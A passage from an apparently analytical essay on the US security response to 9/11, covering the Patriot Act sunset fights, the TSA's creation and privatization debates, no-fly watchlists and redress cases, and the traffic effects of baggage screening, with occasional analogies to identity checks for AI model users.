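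The 2005 deadline did force a fight over renewal. Senate Democrats threatened to block it unless Congress raised the standard of evidence for obtaining business records, and that December the Senate agreed to a six-month extension to allow more talks, according to the Los Angeles Times article *New Life for Patriot Act Is No Bush Win*. The House cut the extension to about five weeks. The renewal that Bush signed in March 2006 tightened the business-records rules and made all but two of the expiring provisions permanent, according to Smith (2011) in *USA PATRIOT Act Expiring Provisions*. Congress later extended those two, which covered roving wiretaps and business records, to May 2011.

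A deadline also did not give Congress the information it needed. Librarians had campaigned against Section 215 because they feared agents would monitor what people read, and Congress added special protection for libraries without finding out how often the FBI used the power. A later review found only 36 business-records orders in five years, none of them for library records. The number of orders is a weak guide to how many people they affect, although Bendix and Quirk treat the low number as proof that the fears were baseless. In 2013, leaks by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using Section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans.

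Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015, nearly fourteen years after the Patriot Act passed, when Section 215 was again about to expire. The sunset clause helped to restrain the government because the deadline gave critics leverage that they lacked over the permanent powers, but they also needed the facts that Snowden had leaked.

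## The creation of the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security

On 19 November 2001 President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act (2001), which created the TSA. Congress set no end date for the agency, though a few weeks earlier it had set one for most of the Patriot Act's new surveillance powers.

### Federal screeners or private ones

The Senate passed its bill 100 to 0 on 11 October. It would have made screeners federal employees answering to the Attorney General. On 1 November the House passed a different bill, backed by Bush, which placed a new agency inside the Transportation Department and left open who would employ the screeners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, most supporters of the House bill wanted private screeners to work under uniformed federal supervisors.

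Supporters of federal screeners pointed to the contractors' record. In March 2001 the Transportation Department's inspector general had found that baggage screeners checked fewer bags in a day than their new explosives-detection machines could handle in an hour. Supporters argued that closer supervision of the same companies wouldn't persuade the public that flying was safe. Opponents expected an expensive bureaucracy that might screen no better and whose civil-service rules would make bad employees hard to dismiss. The FAA estimated that an all-federal workforce would need 28,000 people and cost about $1.8 billion a year.

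The compromise gave the Senate its federal screeners and the House its new agency in the Transportation Department. Congress addressed the worry about dismissals by letting the agency set screeners' pay and fire them outside the usual civil-service rules, and by forbidding them to strike. Up to five airports could keep private screeners for a trial period, and about three years after the Act any airport could apply to go back to them.

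The two chambers agreed on most other things. The Congressional Research Service lists only two major conflicts in the final talks, over who should employ the screeners and which department should be in charge. Both bills strengthened cockpit doors, added air marshals and let trained pilots carry guns. Neither limited the size or number of airliners. That Congress argued instead about who would check the passengers is good evidence for the first part of the prediction.

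### The duties and their deadlines

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Some form of screening for every checked bag | 60 days (18 January 2002) |
| Passenger and crew lists, sent ahead for flights to the United States | 60 days |
| Transfer of aviation security from the FAA to the TSA | 3 months |
| Federal screeners at all but the trial airports | 1 year (19 November 2002) |
| Explosives-detection machines for every checked bag | 31 December 2002 |
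| Stronger cockpit doors, locked in flight | "As soon as possible" |
| Air marshals on all flights that present high security risks | No date |

The first baggage deadline was easier to meet than it looks. Until the screening machines arrived, an airport could search bags by hand, use dogs as part of the search, or confirm that the owner of each bag had boarded, although this last method does not stop a bomber who is willing to die.

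Congress let the FAA skip its normal rule-making procedure for cockpit doors. Most airlines had already begun reinforcing the doors voluntarily, and the government had set aside $500 million to help pay for the work. The air marshal programme had to grow greatly, so the Act let the agency hire retired police officers, retired soldiers and laid-off airline crew of any age. The Act also required airlines to give marshals free seats and gave priority to long nonstop flights like the four hijacked on 9/11.

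A less familiar provision resembles the identity checks that people now propose for AI. Before a flight school could train a foreigner to fly an aircraft with a take-off weight of 12,500 pounds or more, it had to send the person's identification to the Attorney General, who had 45 days to forbid the training. The rule also covered training in simulators. Congress was controlling access to a dangerous skill by screening students, and those who passed could take the full training.

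The Act also gave the head of the TSA unusual freedom to make rules. If he decided that transportation security required a rule immediately, he could issue it without public consultation or a cost-benefit analysis. A board of mostly cabinet members and intelligence and security officials had 30 days to approve or reject the rule, which stayed in force unless the board rejected it or he withdrew it. Many of the checkpoint rules familiar to travellers could therefore take effect overnight.

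### Hiring a workforce in a year

The new agency needed screeners before it could hire its own, so the Act let it take over the airlines' contracts with the screening companies. For much of 2002, passengers could still be checked by the same private screeners, now working for the government. Airlines could also hand over their screening equipment free of charge.

Meanwhile the agency had to recruit federal screeners. Applicants had to be US citizens with a high-school diploma or equivalent experience, pass a background check and an aptitude test, and speak and read English well enough to deal with passengers and their documents. They also had to meet physical standards, including for colour vision, because the X-ray machines use colour to mark different materials. Veterans got preference. Training took at least 40 hours in a classroom and 60 hours on the job, followed by an exam. Training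 later became longer, and in April 2026 the agency's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, told Congress that it takes four to six months to train a new officer, according to The Spokesman-Review's *TSA looks to privatize amid continued funding lapse woes*.

In *How We Began*, the TSA calls this "the largest civilian undertaking in the history of the U.S. government" and claims to have met the deadlines Congress set. That somewhat overstates its record on baggage screening, because in late 2002 Congress gave airports that couldn't install the machines in time up to another year.

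Soon after the Act passed, estimates of its total cost rose as high as $5 billion, although that figure included marshals and equipment as well as the screeners in the FAA's earlier estimate. To help pay for it, Congress introduced a security fee of $2.50 each time a passenger boarded a flight, up to $5 for a one-way trip or $10 for a round trip.

The airlines could be charged too, but only if the passenger fee fell short, and Congress capped their total payment at what they had spent on screening in 2000. The industry therefore shed a responsibility it had long resisted, and passengers and taxpayers took on nearly all of the extra cost. This benefit came on top of the September rescue and fits the third part of the prediction.

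### The move to Homeland Security

The TSA spent little more than a year in the Transportation Department. On 25 November 2002, six days after the deadline for federal screeners, Bush signed the Homeland Security Act. It merged 22 agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security, much as the Hart-Rudman commission had suggested before the attacks. The TSA joined the new department in March 2003.

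The TSA's transfer to the Department of Homeland Security reopened a question that Congress had settled in the House's favour in 2001. The House had treated aviation security as a transport matter, best handled by people who understood airlines, while the Senate had seen it as law enforcement. Homeland Security was closer to the Senate's view. The FAA, which regulated the airlines, was now in a different department from the checkpoint staff, and TSA officials had less reason to worry about flight schedules than FAA officials had before 2001.

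Merging the agencies also gave them a shared budget, which has hurt the TSA badly in 2026. Congress failed to fund the department from mid-February, and the partial shutdown lasted 76 days. Screeners had to work without pay, many stayed at home or quit, and queues grew. McNeill told the April hearing that, counting an earlier shutdown, her agency had been without funding for 109 days of the fiscal year and its staff had missed nearly $1 billion in pay.

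### How well the screening works

The agency has performed poorly in tests. *Lee and Tuberville Introduce Bill to Abolish the TSA* (2025), from Senator Mike Lee's office, quotes Lee as saying that it has "repeatedly failed tests to find weapons and explosives". Lee wants to close the agency, but there is evidence for his charge. In 2015, leaked results from undercover tests by the department's inspector general showed that screeners had missed most of the mock weapons and bombs. The government classifies most of the detailed results, so outsiders can't tell how much performance has changed since.

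Screening may deter attacks even if it fails undercover tests. The testers know the procedures and lose little if caught, whereas a real attacker risks the whole plot. A group might therefore choose another target even if the checkpoint misses many weapons, but nobody can count the plots that screening deterred.

The years without a repeat of September 2001 are fairly weak evidence that the new security system works, because attacks on that scale are rare anyway. If they would otherwise have happened at random, once every 25 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 25 years would be about 37 per cent even if every new measure were worthless. Defenders of the system nevertheless prefer to cite this record. At a House hearing in May 2026, the head of Dallas Fort Worth airport said that the system, meaning both private and federal screening, "has been safe for 25 years", according to NPR's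 *TSA's New 'Gold+' Program To Boost Private Security Screening*. Officials before 2001 had wrongly made the same inference from a quiet decade.

Even if the new measures did prevent an attack, it would be hard to tell which one was responsible. Within about a year the government had locked the cockpits, put marshals on flights, hired federal screeners, enlarged its watchlists and gone to war against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Passengers had also learned that a hijacker might intend to kill them all, so they had a reason to fight back. These changes applied to every airport at nearly the same time, so there was no unprotected group of flights for comparison.

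Federal and private screening can be compared, which bears on the narrower question that divided Congress in 2001. Twenty airports now use private screeners under the Screening Partnership Program, which grew out of the opt-out clause. San Francisco is among the largest, and its first contractor, Covenant Aviation Security, worked there for 24 years. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *City of Atlanta officials say security privatization not necessary* (2026) reports on a study that the city commissioned after the shutdown. Only 4.2 per cent of US travellers pass through the 20 airports, and the private screeners receive the same training as federal ones and comparable pay. The study found no difference in cost between private and federal screening.

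That result isn't surprising, because the 2001 Act requires contractors to match federal pay and benefits, and the TSA chooses, pays and supervises the companies. The airports have tested a change of employer with nearly everything else held constant. This suggests that the fiercest argument of autumn 2001, over who should employ the screeners, concerned a choice that made little difference to passengers. However, Atlanta alone handles more travellers than all 20 private-screening airports combined, and no airport of its size has tried the model.

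### Attempts to shrink or abolish the agency

The TSA is much larger than the FAA's estimate of 28,000 screeners suggested. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would give the agency $11.7 billion (Airport Industry-News, *TSA sets out $11.7bn budget request for 2027 to facilitate technology upgrades*). The same request would cut 8,385 positions and leave 53,199 (Washington Examiner, *TSA proposes over 8,000 job cuts to Congress in new budget*), which implies a starting total of about 61,600. McNeill (2025) testified to Congress that the agency had screened 904 million passengers in 2024 and that passenger numbers had reached record highs.

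The most drastic proposal is the *Abolish TSA Act of 2025*, which Lee and Senator Tommy Tuberville introduced in March 2025. It would close the agency three years after becoming law and transfer screening to private companies, overseen by a new FAA office whose staff could not do any screening. That would be close to the arrangement that failed in 2001, except that the airlines would not necessarily hire the contractors. The bill would keep the checkpoints, which shows that even the agency's harshest critics largely accept routine screening. However, one clause could limit that screening, because it bars the government's plan from requiring contractors to carry out searches without a warrant, and an ordinary bag check is such a search.

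The administration has tried a more gradual approach. Its 2027 budget request would require small airports to join the Screening Partnership Program. The administration says this would save $52 million, less than half of one per cent of the agency's budget. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) objected that the plan would force nearly 250 of the country's 440 airports to switch. The main airline association also opposed it, arguing that each airport should choose for itself.

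A voluntary scheme for larger airports, called Gold+, began in May 2026. It would have let contractors buy and run the scanning equipment as well as supply the staff. Tampa and Charleston opted in, and Des Moines considered it. In July a TSA employee told CNN that some colleagues had cried at a staff meeting in Tampa and others had immediately filed for retirement (Skores and Luhby, 2026, *TSA security to be privatized at Tampa International Airport*). Tampa withdrew on 24 August, and within hours the TSA cancelled the scheme, before any airport had switched. The agency instead promised an "evolved" version of the existing programme, without saying what would change (Vasile, 2026, *TSA Scraps ‘Gold+’*).

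The TSA cancelled the privatization plan under a new administrator, David Cummins. *Trump nominates David Cummins to head the TSA* (Bedayn, 2026) reports that he had been a senior vice president at the government contractor Serco. He might therefore have been expected to favour the plan. AFAR's *TSA’s Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled* notes that the agency has never given a specific reason for dropping it.

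### Why the agency is hard to close

The most visible obstacle is the workforce. The American Federation of Government Employees, which represents about 47,000 TSA officers, campaigned against Gold+, criticized the airports that showed interest and sued the agency for records about the scheme's design. This pressure may have caused the cancellation, but that is a guess. The union's influence has limits, since it couldn't get its members paid during the shutdown and is still fighting the administration in court over collective bargaining.

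Replacing the staff is also risky. Atlanta has about 1,300 TSA employees, and the airport's managers saw no way to move them all to a contractor at once without endangering operations. Switching would not have solved the problem that prompted the study, either. CBS News' *Atlanta airport officials recommend keeping TSA screeners after privatization study* explains that private screeners kept getting paid during the shutdown only because their employers covered the wages without government reimbursement. In a longer shutdown, the companies might have run out of money.

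The TSA (2023) expected the passenger fee to cover about $2.5 billion of its operating costs in fiscal year 2023, roughly a quarter of its total budget. Congress originally reserved the fee for aviation security but now diverts part of the revenue to other purposes. Airlines for America's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026) puts the diversion at $1.68 billion for fiscal year 2027, which goes towards paying down debt. If Congress abolished both the agency and the fee, it would have to replace that money, so even lawmakers with no attachment to the TSA have a reason to keep the fee.

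Private companies also have a stake in screening. When the TSA awarded the San Francisco contract to a rival firm, VMD, Covenant challenged the decision before the Government Accountability Office and lost, according to AviationPros' *SFO to Transition Security Screening Contract to VMD Corp*. Contractors compete for this work, but all of them lose business if there is less screening. Privatization could therefore weaken the union and still leave an industry that lobbies for checkpoints.

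Fear of blame may matter more than any of these interests. If Congress closed the TSA and a bomber boarded an aircraft a year later, voters would blame the politicians who had closed it, even if a federal screener would have missed the bomb too. If nothing happened, those politicians would get little credit for the money saved. Keeping the agency is therefore safer for each official, even one who privately doubts that it does much good. The managers in Tampa and Atlanta faced a smaller version of that choice.

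An agency that checked the users of AI models would probably need far fewer people than the TSA, since the developers already inspect requests with their own software and staff. Without a large union or a workforce spread across hundreds of towns, it might be easier to close. But the official who closed it would run the same risk of blame after the next attack, and companies that sold identity checks to AI developers would have as much reason as Covenant to want the checks to continue.

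## No-fly lists, Secure Flight and identity documents

Besides searching for dangerous objects at the checkpoint, the TSA uses a separate programme, Secure Flight, to look for dangerous people before they reach the airport. Airlines send the TSA each passenger's name, sex and date of birth, and can't issue a boarding pass until these have been compared with government watchlists and the result comes back. Secure Flight is the clearest case of access control in the aviation response, because it limits who may board without changing the aircraft or the schedule.

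### From a nomination to a boarding pass

The process starts when an intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates someone. *Terrorist Watchlist*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two routes. For suspected international terrorism, the name goes to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which keeps a central database of suspects and the classified intelligence about them. For suspected terrorism that is purely domestic, only the FBI can make the nomination. The FBI's Threat Screening Center makes the final decision in both cases and maintains the terrorist watchlist, an unclassified but sensitive collection of names, birth dates, photographs and fingerprints.

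The usual standard for nominating someone to the watchlist is reasonable suspicion. The agency must know or reasonably suspect that the person is engaged in terrorism, has engaged in it or intends to. Preparing or aiding an attack also counts. This standard is lower than probable cause, which police need to arrest someone, and no judge reviews the nomination.

To be placed on the No Fly List, a suspect must also pose a threat of violence. The threat must be either to an aircraft, the American homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of a violent act of terrorism anywhere that the suspect is capable of carrying out. The list can therefore bar people from flying even when their suspected plans have nothing to do with aircraft.

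The consequences for travellers depend on which part of the watchlist they are on:

| Part of the watchlist | Who is on it | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Suspects who meet the test of violence | No boarding on flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Suspects who meet further criteria that the government keeps secret | Extra screening, and sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
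| Expanded Selectee List | Other suspects with enough identifying details on record | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other suspects | People who meet only the basic standard | Refusal of entry or citizenship for permanent residents |
| Exceptions | Associates of suspects who do not themselves meet the standard | Loss of faster airport screening, extra immigration checks |

As the last row shows, an American whom no agency reasonably suspects of anything can lose a travel benefit because of a connection to someone else.

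The federal regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Request for and transmission of information to TSA* requires airlines to collect a passenger's full name, sex and date of birth at least 72 hours before departure if the booking exists by then. Airlines must also ask for a redress number, which the government issues to some people who have had trouble with the lists. Visitors who want to enter the secure part of an airport without flying must provide the same details. A traveller who refuses to provide them may be denied boarding, according to the privacy notice in Lufthansa's *Secure Flight*.

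Secure Flight then looks for matches. A name alone is a poor identifier because many people can share it, and transliteration from Arabic or Russian can produce several spellings. TSA's *Secure Flight basics* explains that the agency added date of birth and gender so that it would mistake fewer people for someone on a list.

Finally, the system sends the airline an instruction about the boarding pass. Most passengers are cleared and never notice the check. If someone appears to match the Selectee List, the airline prints a pass marked so that checkpoint officers search that passenger more thoroughly. If someone may match the No Fly List, the airline must withhold the pass until the TSA has worked out whether the traveller is the person on the list.

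### From twelve names to more than a million

On 11 September 2001 the FAA was still working from its list of 12 names. Cathal Flynn, the FAA's former head of civil aviation security, told the 9/11 Commission in January 2004 that he had first heard of the State Department's far longer list at the previous day's hearing (Farmer, *The Ground Truth*). The government therefore first had to combine information it already had, and in 2003 it created a single centre to do so.

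The combined list grew quickly. The No Fly List had 47,000 people, more than ten times its size when Barack Obama took office in 2009, according to leaked documents in The Intercept's *Watch Commander* (2014). In June 2016 it held about 81,000 records and the Selectee List another 28,000, according to a joint answer to Congress by NCTC and FBI (2016). These seem to be the latest official figures for the two lists. The whole watchlist then had about a million records. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* cites a federal privacy board's January 2025 count of more than a million people, including about 6,000 Americans.

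US citizens and permanent residents made up only about 1 per cent of the No Fly List in 2016, or fewer than 1,000 records. Most of the people on it were foreigners who couldn't vote in American elections and had little access to American courts, which helps to explain how the list could grow so much without a political fight.

For most of the 2000s, the government sent the lists to the airlines, and each airline used its own software to compare them with its reservations. Travellers whose names resembled one on a list ran into trouble repeatedly. In 2004 Senator Edward Kennedy told a hearing that airline staff had stopped him several times for this reason. As a senator, he could telephone the head of Homeland Security about the problem, which few other travellers could do.

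The TSA's first plan to take over this work, CAPPS II, was far more ambitious. It was named after the computer program that had selected some of the hijackers for checks on their bags. CAPPS II would have confirmed passengers' identities against commercial databases and given every passenger a risk score. Passengers with high scores could have been questioned by police or barred from boarding. Groups on the left and right objected, and airlines that had handed over passenger records for tests of such systems were sued. In February 2004, congressional auditors found that the TSA had fully dealt with only one of eight problems Congress wanted solved, which included accuracy, privacy and a way to correct errors. The government abandoned CAPPS II that summer.

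The failure of CAPPS II shows a limit to what the public and Congress would accept, even within three years of the attacks. A watchlist inconveniences a minority, and most voters can assume they are not on it, but CAPPS II would have graded all passengers using records they couldn't see.

Secure Flight survived because it was narrower. It checks whether a passenger is a particular suspect and doesn't try to predict which unknown passengers are dangerous. Even so, the final rule wasn't published until 28 October 2008, seven years after the attacks (Federal Register, 2008), and the TSA needed about two more years to take over matching from all the airlines. In the rule's responses to public comments, the TSA distinguished the few details Secure Flight would collect from an airline's full reservation record.

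The TSA initially planned to match passengers against only the No Fly and Selectee lists. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined whether leaving out the rest of the watchlist created a weakness (DHS OIG, 2009). In December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit. In response, the government created the Expanded Selectee List, which covers everyone else on the watchlist whose record includes a full name and date of birth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database and Preventing Terrorist Travel* (2016).

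But the new list would not have caught Abdulmutallab, given the records at the time. His father had warned American officials in Nigeria about him, and his name was in the NCTC's database, but nobody had moved it to the watchlist. Checking passengers against more of the watchlist couldn't fix that failure at the nomination stage.

### PreCheck and REAL ID

The same system also identifies passengers who need less checking. In 2011 the TSA began PreCheck, which offers faster screening to travellers who volunteer for a background check that includes a comparison with the watchlist. According to the Congressional Research Service, they could keep their shoes on and leave laptops and liquids in their bags. Secure Flight receives lists of these low-risk travellers and sends the airline the corresponding boarding-pass result, according to PolicyRisk's *TSA Tweaks Passenger Info Grab for Secure Flights*.

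Yamat reports that the TSA started PreCheck because screening was taking longer and it wanted to get vetted travellers through more efficiently. Spending less time on them leaves officers more time for everyone else, which could improve security as well as convenience if the background check is hard to cheat. PreCheck also gives people a reason to volunteer their details, and AI companies can do the same by giving verified customers fuller access. But an attacker with a clean record could also join PreCheck, and would then face a lighter search than an unvetted traveller.

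Both the watchlist and PreCheck depend on knowing who a passenger is. Many of the hijackers had American driving licences or identity cards, and some had obtained them by fraud. The 9/11 Commission recommended federal standards for such documents, and Bush signed the REAL ID Act in May 2005. It requires states to check an applicant's identity, birth date and right to be in the country before issuing a compliant licence. The Act bars federal agencies from accepting noncompliant licences for certain purposes, including boarding a commercial flight.

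The TSA took twenty years to start enforcing the Act at checkpoints. States objected to the cost and to what many people saw as a national identity card, and the government postponed the deadline several times. Enforcement began on 7 May 2025, according to Blue Sky News' *TSA to Charge Fee to Travelers Without REAL ID in 2026*. By the time the TSA announced the fee, more than 94 per cent of passengers had a compliant licence or another accepted document, such as a passport.

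Passengers without a REAL ID could still fly at no charge if officers confirmed their identity by hand. On 1 February 2026, the TSA introduced a paid service called ConfirmID, according to its *$45 Fee Option for Air Travelers Without a REAL ID* (2026). The traveller pays $45 and submits a name, address and date of birth. If the TSA can verify the traveller's identity, the clearance covers any number of flights for up to ten days. Afar's *Still Don't Have a Real ID?* notes that the agency first proposed a fee of $18, that the fee is non-refundable, and that someone who pays may still fail the check and miss the flight. The charge was still in force in mid-November, according to Money Talks News' *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45* (2026).

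The TSA says compliance has improved, with an early estimate that 95 to 99 per cent of travellers now show an accepted document (TripInfo, *TSA Successfully Rolls Out TSA ConfirmID*, 2026). The lower end of that range is barely above the earlier 94 per cent. The range is also wide, since four percentage points is about 36 million trips a year at 2024 passenger numbers.

REAL ID supports the fourth part of the prediction, that the rules will outlast the fear. The government tightened the rule on travellers two decades after the law passed, with no new attack to prompt it. Opponents of an emergency law may also delay it for years and still lose, because a later administration can enforce it if it hasn't been repealed.

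### Why most of the people a test flags are innocent

Attackers are so rare among air passengers that even a very accurate test for finding them would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose passengers make 900 million trips a year, close to the number the TSA screened in 2024, and attackers make 90 of them, which is almost certainly far more than the real number. Suppose also that a test catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags only one innocent traveller in 1,000, which is much more accurate than any known way of judging a stranger's intentions. Each year, the test would correctly flag about 89 trips by attackers and wrongly flag about 900,000 by innocent travellers.

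- Attackers flagged: 90 × 0.99 ≈ 89
- Innocent travellers flagged: 899,999,910 × 0.001 ≈ 900,000
- Chance that a flagged traveller is an attacker: 89 ÷ (89 + 900,000) ≈ 1 in 10,000

The test would miss about one attacker a year, and officers would have to handle 900,000 false alarms to find the other 89. For half of the flagged travellers to be attackers, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10 million. If there were fewer attackers, that rate would have to be even lower.

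Whether the test is worth using depends on what happens to the people it flags, because weak evidence can justify a search without justifying a ban. If each false alarm leads to a 15-minute search, the searches take up 225,000 hours of travellers' time a year. Many people would accept that to catch 89 attackers, but banning 900,000 innocent people from flying would be indefensible.

This example fits a system like CAPPS II better than it fits a watchlist. Agencies put people on a watchlist because of specific information, so a correct match should be much stronger evidence than a flag from a general test. But the rarity of attackers is still a problem when agencies decide whom to nominate. Very few of the million or so people on the watchlist will ever attack anyone. The documents obtained by The Intercept described 280,000 people, more than 40 per cent of the watchlist at the time, as having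 "no recognized terrorist group affiliation". Some of them may have been dangerous, since a lone attacker has no group, but the number suggests that agencies were nominating people very broadly.

Matching also produces false alarms. The TSA said that Secure Flight cleared more than 99 per cent of passengers before they reached the airport. At 2024 passenger numbers, the remainder could be up to 9 million trips a year, many times the number of people on the lists.

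### Challenging a listing

Travellers who think a watchlist has caused them trouble can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). If the TSA has confused a traveller with someone on the watchlist, it adds the traveller to a Cleared List to prevent the same mistake. The traveller may also receive a redress number to enter when booking.

US citizens and permanent residents sent DHS TRIP about 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO found that only 289 concerned the terrorist watchlist. Many of the others came from people whom the TSA had picked at random for extra screening. Of the 289, 21 were cases of mistaken identity. The other 268 people were on the watchlist, and after review the government removed 88 of them and moved 9 to a less restrictive part of it.

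More than a third of the listed people who complained therefore got some relief, which is a high share for a list that is supposed to contain people whom the government reasonably suspects of terrorism. This suggests that the larger problem for Americans is now that some people are wrongly on the list, which better matching can't fix. The figure doesn't prove that a third of the watchlist is wrong, because people with a good case are probably more likely to complain, and some may have been listed for good reason until their circumstances changed.

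Most people can't check whether they are listed, because the government's policy is neither to confirm nor to deny it. The government argues that an answer could reveal how investigators work or lead a suspect to destroy evidence. That argument is stronger for someone who doesn't yet know that the FBI is interested than for someone an airline has already turned away, who will have a good idea why.

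The courts have forced some changes. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, tried to fly from San Francisco in January 2005, and police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An FBI agent had mistakenly put her on the No Fly List by filling in a form the wrong way round. She sued, and the government fought the case for years, partly by claiming that the information was secret. The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. In 2014 a federal judge ordered the government to correct her records.

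Later in 2014, in *Latif v. Holder*, a federal judge in Oregon ruled for a group of US citizens and permanent residents who could not fly and could not find out why. She held that the redress process violated their constitutional right to due process because it gave them no meaningful way to contest their status. DHS now tells Americans refused boarding whether they are on the No Fly List, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat*, and gives reasons when it thinks it can. They can then submit evidence and appeal to the head of the TSA. An appeals court accepted the new process in 2019.

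Few people have used it. Nine Americans asked for more information during the period GAO studied. The government moved one from the No Fly List to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. One person appealed to the head of the TSA and stayed on the list.

People who face only extra searches have a weaker constitutional claim to protection than people who can't board a flight at all. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled against a group of American citizens who described long delays and questioning at airports and borders. It held that these burdens did not restrict their liberty enough to entitle them to the procedures they wanted.

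The Supreme Court considered the No Fly List in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, a US citizen who had lived in Sudan, claimed that the government had put him on the list without due process and because of his race, national origin and religion. According to Justia's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed him in 2016 and then argued that the case was moot. It promised not to relist him based on "currently available information".

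The Court unanimously allowed the case to continue. *Supreme Court rules no-fly list dispute can go forward* (Howe on the Court, 2024) explains that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct during a lawsuit has a "formidable burden" to show that it won't start again. Otherwise the government could remove people from the list when they sued and relist them once a judge had dismissed the case. The government's promise to Fikre did not rule out relisting him if he repeated whatever had put him on the list the first time. The government warned that letting such cases continue could expose classified information, but the Court was not persuaded.

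The ruling was narrow. The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch called it "provisional". The government could still try to show that the dispute was over, and the Court did not decide whether Fikre's listing had been lawful. The decision still matters because a lawsuit can lead to a removal from the list. When someone who has complained to DHS TRIP also sues, the Threat Screening Center asks the relevant agencies for any new information within ten days. Before *Fikre*, a removal at that point could end the case before a judge had examined the evidence.

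### Known suspects and first-time attackers

The best argument for the lists is that two of the 2001 hijackers were on the State Department's list and flew under their own names. If the FAA had used that list, the airline could have turned both men away from American Airlines Flight 77, and their arrest might have exposed the rest of the plot. The check would have caused other passengers almost no inconvenience.

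But the other 17 hijackers, including all 14 on the other three aircraft, weren't on that list. A terrorist group can choose members whom the authorities don't know and send them on ordinary trips first to find out who gets extra attention. The lists make planning harder for a known group, which may be a large benefit, but they do much less against someone with no record who acts alone.

Being on a list also doesn't stop a person from attacking somewhere other than an aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database* notes that Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, had reportedly been on the watchlist while the FBI was investigating him. The FBI had closed its investigation well before the attack. If everyone stayed on the watchlist after an investigation found too little evidence, he might have received closer attention, but many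 innocent people would also have stayed on the list.

Outsiders can't easily test the charge of discrimination. Yamat reports that civil liberties advocates warned that secret criteria and inaccurate lists would encourage profiling by race or religion. Fikre made a similar claim about his own case. The government could answer part of this criticism by publishing how many people of each nationality or religion it lists and how many it later removes. But the Threat Screening Center doesn't publish even the total number of people listed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. A bill from December 2025 would require the FBI to report the number of listed Americans to Congress every year, according to Congress.wiki's *Terrorist Watchlist Modification Review Act* (2025).

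Errors in the watchlist also do more harm than they did when it only determined who could fly. Federal agencies now use it when they review applications for passports, security clearances and immigration, and when they run background checks for guns and explosives. Police officers who stop a listed driver receive a warning to approach with caution. The Senate Homeland Security Committee found it unclear how widely the list circulates outside the federal government.

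A short list of people about whom the government has specific evidence seems worth keeping, especially now that birth dates distinguish most people who share a name. The case for a list of a million people is weaker, because each added name is less likely to belong to a real attacker and someone listed by mistake may never find out. The government could keep most of the benefit by reserving bans for the strongest evidence, searching the other suspects more carefully and removing names unless an agency renewed them. Even a perfect list would contain only people the authorities already suspected, which is why the TSA still searches everyone else.

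## Baggage screening and the travellers who drove instead

TSA searches of passengers and their bags take time, and some travellers responded by driving or staying at home. Driving is much more dangerous than flying the same distance, so a rule that made flying safer could still have increased deaths on the road, even though air travel as a whole later recovered.

### How many travellers baggage screening put off

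*The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) studies the arrival of federal screeners and the screening of all checked bags for explosives, the two changes of 2002 that passengers were most likely to notice. Before the attacks, only about 5 per cent of checked bags went through any screening. Under the new rule, passengers at most airports checked in, then took their bags to a separate area for testing. The larger machines were the size of an SUV and raised false alarms on almost 30 per cent of bags, which staff then had to examine further.

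These changes could have raised or lowered demand. Surveys found that the new measures made passengers feel safer, but 63 per cent of travellers in one poll said airport security was becoming more of a hassle.

To find out which effect was larger, the three Cornell professors combined ticket data from 1999 to 2003 with the TSA's announcements of when each airport had made each change. Airports changed over on different dates, which allowed a comparison. New York's JFK airport began screening bags on 29 October 2002, for example, while Atlanta started around the end of the year. Fear of terrorism or a weak economy should have affected both airports that quarter, but only JFK's passengers faced the new bag checks for most of November and December. The effect of screening is therefore roughly:

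(change in JFK's passengers) − (change in Atlanta's passengers)

The study made this kind of comparison across the whole country, allowing for lasting differences between airlines and routes. A building project or another local problem at JFK could have produced the same result, so the study also counted passengers who were only changing planes there. Many local problems would have affected those passengers too, but they didn't go through security again.

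Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6 per cent, and by just over 9 per cent at the 50 busiest airports. The number of connecting passengers didn't fall. Airlines neither raised fares nor cut flights when baggage screening began, so their decisions don't explain the loss. On trips of less than 500 miles, which are the easiest to drive, the fall at the busiest airports was about 16 per cent. Federal passenger screening had almost no effect on passenger numbers, perhaps because extra staff and greater public confidence made up for stricter searches.

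The paper also checked whether a short delay could plausibly matter so much. It put the full cost of a typical one-way trip at $330, made up of a $180 fare and six hours of the traveller's time at $25 an hour. A 30-minute delay adds $12.50, or 3.8 per cent. Earlier research suggested that demand falls by at least 1.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, so the delay should reduce travel by about 6 per cent. But the paper had no measurement of the actual delay, and if it was 15 minutes, the predicted fall would be only half as large.

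The estimate of 6 per cent is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1 to 11 per cent. Exact start dates were unavailable for 33 of the 50 busiest airports, so the study assumed 1 January 2003. After that date almost no unscreened airports remained for comparison, so the study covers only the early months of a new procedure, when queues were probably at their worst. The authors expected demand to recover as airports invested in better equipment.

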